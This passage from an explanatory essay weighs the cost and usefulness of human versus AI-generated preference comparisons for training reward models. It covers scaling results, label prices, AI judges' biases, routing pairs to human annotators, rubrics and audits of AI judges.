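In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used real people's votes on a much larger scale. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net upvotes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tested them on other datasets.

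| Type of test | Example | Effect of more training data on test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting errors in a well-written answer | Fell for models of every size |
| Objective | Picking the correct answer to a math problem | Fell consistently for the largest model, but not for the smallest |
| Subjective | Predicting votes on Chatbot Arena | No improvement |

Several details count against a noise ceiling as the explanation for the last row. No model can get its loss below the entropy of people's choices, but that limit would only stop the loss from falling further, and the loss on subjective tests sometimes rose. Two of the three subjective tests also showed no benefit from more data, even though GPT-4 was the main annotator for one and the other used HelpSteer2, whose makers had filtered its labels for agreement.

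Other training also produced better predictions of the Arena votes. The largest model's accuracy was 66.7% after further training on about 7,000 ordinary preference pairs and 68.9% after further training on about 800,000. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* reached 79.8% on the same benchmark. Its training data came from more than 40 public sources, so it could have included some of the test votes. If it didn't, the highest achievable accuracy is at least about 80%.

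Wang and colleagues suggest that style is the cause. As training continued, their models relied less on length and formatting, while Arena voters and GPT-4 still rewarded both. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, a model early in training picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer than the rejected one, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. After that, its accuracy kept improving only on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter.

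Style explains part of the result. After the researchers adjusted for it, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the human-labeled tests. But more training data still didn't help, and the adjustment barely affected the results on HelpSteer2. The researchers call the lack of a trend an open question. A mismatch that goes beyond style seems a more likely explanation than noise, because people who vote on technical answers may want different things from people who use a chatbot. If so, learning the voters' preferences more precisely would do little to predict what chatbot users prefer.

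### What a comparison costs

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one comparison at $1 or more from a human, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent from an AI model. The AI figure still looks right at current prices. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $12 per million output tokens. At those rates, a comparison in which the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 would cost about 0.7 cents, though one that required several thousand tokens of reasoning would cost a few cents. For *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), researchers paid 1 to 2 cents per pair for AI models to both write and label the responses.

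The price of human labels varies with the skill involved. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour, or about $42 for a comparison that takes ten minutes. Simple labels are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), classifying a TikTok comment cost 8.3 cents with a person and 0.1 cents with an AI model.

The advertised price can also mislead, because developers pay for work they later discard. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers 41 cents per item to judge how writers had used the word "they". After the researchers removed unreliable workers, each usable answer had cost 93 cents. Local students cost 69 cents, so they may have been better value despite the higher initial price.

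Large developers usually buy comparisons through a data company. The textbook describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000, with data delivered weekly for six weeks. At $1 to $10 per comparison, $500,000 would buy 50,000 to 500,000 of them. Buyers expect to throw away much of the early data while they refine the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The textbook estimates that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used to train a finished model.

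At these prices, expanding a dataset from 30,000 to 300,000 human comparisons costs between $270,000 and $2.7 million and, by the formula alone, yields a gain of about 11%.

### When an AI judge is the better buy

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human data are "high-noise, low-bias" and AI data are "low-noise, high-bias". Developers can cheaply average out an AI judge's remaining noise. In *RRC* (2026), accuracy kept rising with more votes from the same AI reward model, though each vote added less. Averaging can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as favoring its own responses.

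Suppose a developer can afford either 30,000 human comparisons or 3 million AI comparisons at a hundredth of the price. On the bare formula, the AI comparisons raise the gain by 20%, but the gain is in what the judge values. If the judge's scores have a correlation of r with people's average scores, people receive only r times as much. The AI comparisons are therefore the better buy when r is above 0.83. With ten times the budget, the threshold rises to 0.86, because returns have diminished further. (This calculation assumes normally distributed scores and ignores the noise in the human labels, which would lower both thresholds.)

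It is hard to tell from individual votes whether a judge is above the threshold. A judge with r = 0.83 would pick the response with the higher average score in 81% of random pairs. But if people's score gaps have a standard deviation of 1, that judge would match only 64% of individual votes, and a perfect judge would match 67%. A developer who didn't know the noise ceiling could easily mistake one judge for the other.

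An AI judge removes differences in taste along with the noise. If it always prefers the short necklace answer, the data won't include the preferences of the 40% of people who chose the long one.

Human choices can still improve on a general-purpose judge. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares AI-built websites, notes that a reward model with enough training data from the same domain can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge and cheaper to run. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, having AI models check the training data raised a reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while having people check it raised the score by 2.3. AI checking raised the score by 0.9 points more when the AI models were shown similar examples that people had labeled. The Skywork experiments date from 2025, and today's judges are stronger.

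### Sending only some pairs to people

Developers can also let an AI judge label the easy pairs and pay people to label the rest. In *RLTHF*, GPT-4o labeled a whole dataset, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They had people relabel the pairs whose GPT-4o labels seemed doubtful based on the reward model's scores, then retrained the reward model and repeated the process. They then trained language models on the resulting labels with DPO. The table shows how often each model's responses beat those of the starting model, according to another AI judge.

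| Source of labels | Conversations (HH-RLHF) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels were clearly more useful on the selected pairs than on random ones, but those labels were probably much more consistent than ordinary annotators' choices. The final reward model for HH-RLHF reached 91.8% accuracy on test labels, well above the 75% ceiling that applies when annotators agree as often as Bai and colleagues' did. The label flips described earlier may explain much of this difference. The study's results therefore show that a few labels are enough to teach a model one consistent standard.

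With ordinary annotators, routing would send people many close comparisons, on which a single vote is almost random. *RLTHF* also repeats each human label several times in the training data to give it more weight, which would give any errors more weight too. So routing saves money but doesn't remove noise from the human labels, and the labels on all the other pairs still reflect the AI judge's preferences.

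Human votes can correct an AI judge's average error. The judge labels every pair, people label a random sample, and the difference between their labels on that sample shows how far to adjust the judge's total. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses AI judgments to make chatbot rankings more precise, but points out that even a very accurate judge can't reproduce individual people's noisy choices.

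That noise limits how much a judge can reduce the need for human votes. Suppose two chatbots each win half of their comparisons overall, and annotators agree 63% of the time. Even a judge that predicted every preference probability exactly would reduce the number of human votes needed for a given precision by only 26%, because 74% of the variance in votes comes from chance differences between people's votes on the same pair.

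### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan for each goal. They then trained another model to write plans. A frozen copy of that model graded each plan by the share of criteria it met, subject to seven general guidelines. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals, and approved 84% of the criteria.

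A rubric can reduce the variation in a grader's judgments because the grader has to check the same considerations every time, rather than whichever ones come to mind. But the rubric's author decides which considerations count. If people disagree about how long an answer about a necklace should be, a criterion limiting it to 100 words would settle the disagreement without satisfying anyone who wanted a long answer. People can at least read the criteria and object to them, which they can't do when an AI judge chooses without explanation.

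Rubrics introduce their own errors. Goel and colleagues found that plans grew much longer during early training, since a longer plan is likely to meet more criteria, so they imposed a length limit. They still needed people to compare the finished plans, in a study that took 225 hours of experts' time.

Some developers ask people both to apply fixed rules and to give their preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first checked each response against fixed rules on matters such as safety and factual support, then compared responses side by side. The researchers used these labels to train AI judges. Separating the two tasks keeps a firm standard where one is appropriate and lets annotators express a preference on everything else.

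Automatic checks are the only substitute for human comparisons that can remove noise without introducing another judge's taste. A program can compare a math answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests, and it will give the same result every time. But it tests only the properties it was written to test. The textbook's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A program can reliably check whether a poem follows that rule, but not whether anyone would enjoy it.

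### Whether human comparisons are worth the price

The argument that human comparisons are poor value is mostly about how little usable information they provide for the money. For $10,000, a developer can buy between 1,000 and 10,000 human comparisons or more than a million from an AI model. Many of the human votes will be on closely matched responses, and a single reward model will average away most of what the rest reveal about individual tastes. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the responses in each pair become harder to tell apart while the price of human work stays roughly constant.

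People who defend human data reply that AI judges learned what people like from earlier human data. Using a judge to label more pairs spreads the preferences it has already learned but doesn't test them. If people want something different from a new product, or their tastes change, the judge can't detect the difference. On questions with no checkable answer, people's choices, though noisy, are the most direct evidence of what they want.

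Developers' spending gives this reply some support. According to the textbook, frontier companies still see human preference data as a major competitive advantage. But Lambert adds that the advantage may come from the prompts people write or how they use a product, rather than their comparisons. No study has worked out the best balance of human and AI feedback for different kinds of task.

The arithmetic is convincing for one more anonymous vote on a familiar kind of pair if a good AI judge is available, but much less so for checking the judge. Suppose a developer suspects that a judge overrates long answers. More votes from that judge would repeat any such mistake, so the developer asks people about pairs in which it chose the longer answer. If people prefer the shorter answer 55% of the time, about 380 votes would establish this, at a cost of $380 to $3,800.

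*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies this kind of check to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It uses a limited number of human labels to estimate how often the model agrees with Arena voters, and uses cheaper AI judges to make the estimate more precise. Noise matters less in such an audit than in training, because random errors cancel out in an average and the developer can calculate in advance how many votes to buy.

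### Data that keep their value

Comparisons become less useful for training when a newer model stops writing responses like the ones people judged. Evidence about the annotators should stay useful for longer, but only if the developer records who made each choice. Storing an arbitrary number for each annotator takes almost no effort, but nobody can recover the link between annotators and their choices once it is lost.

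Repeated judgments are also cheap compared with a whole contract. At $5 per comparison, a $500,000 contract buys 100,000 comparisons. Measuring self-agreement to within about three points takes 930 independent repeats, which would cost $4,650, less than 1% of the total. The developer could then tell whether to invest in personalization or in clearer questions.

Strength ratings take one extra click and help developers find close calls later. Because annotators use rating scales differently, the ratings are most useful when a developer can compare each one with the same person's other ratings. Discarding annotators' identities therefore makes the strength ratings less useful as well.

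Clear instructions can make each comparison more valuable from the start. *Skywork-Reward-V2* had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference data with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each set.

| Help given to annotators | Average benchmark score | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Guidelines and a description of each task | 72.1 | +1.1 |
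| Full instructions, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before this checking, so the first gain could be due to chance. The third gain is too large to be explained that way. Some of it probably came from the AI assistants' knowledge, since several of the benchmarks test whether a model can recognize a correct answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that better instructions and tools reduce mistakes, but weaker evidence that they reveal more about taste.
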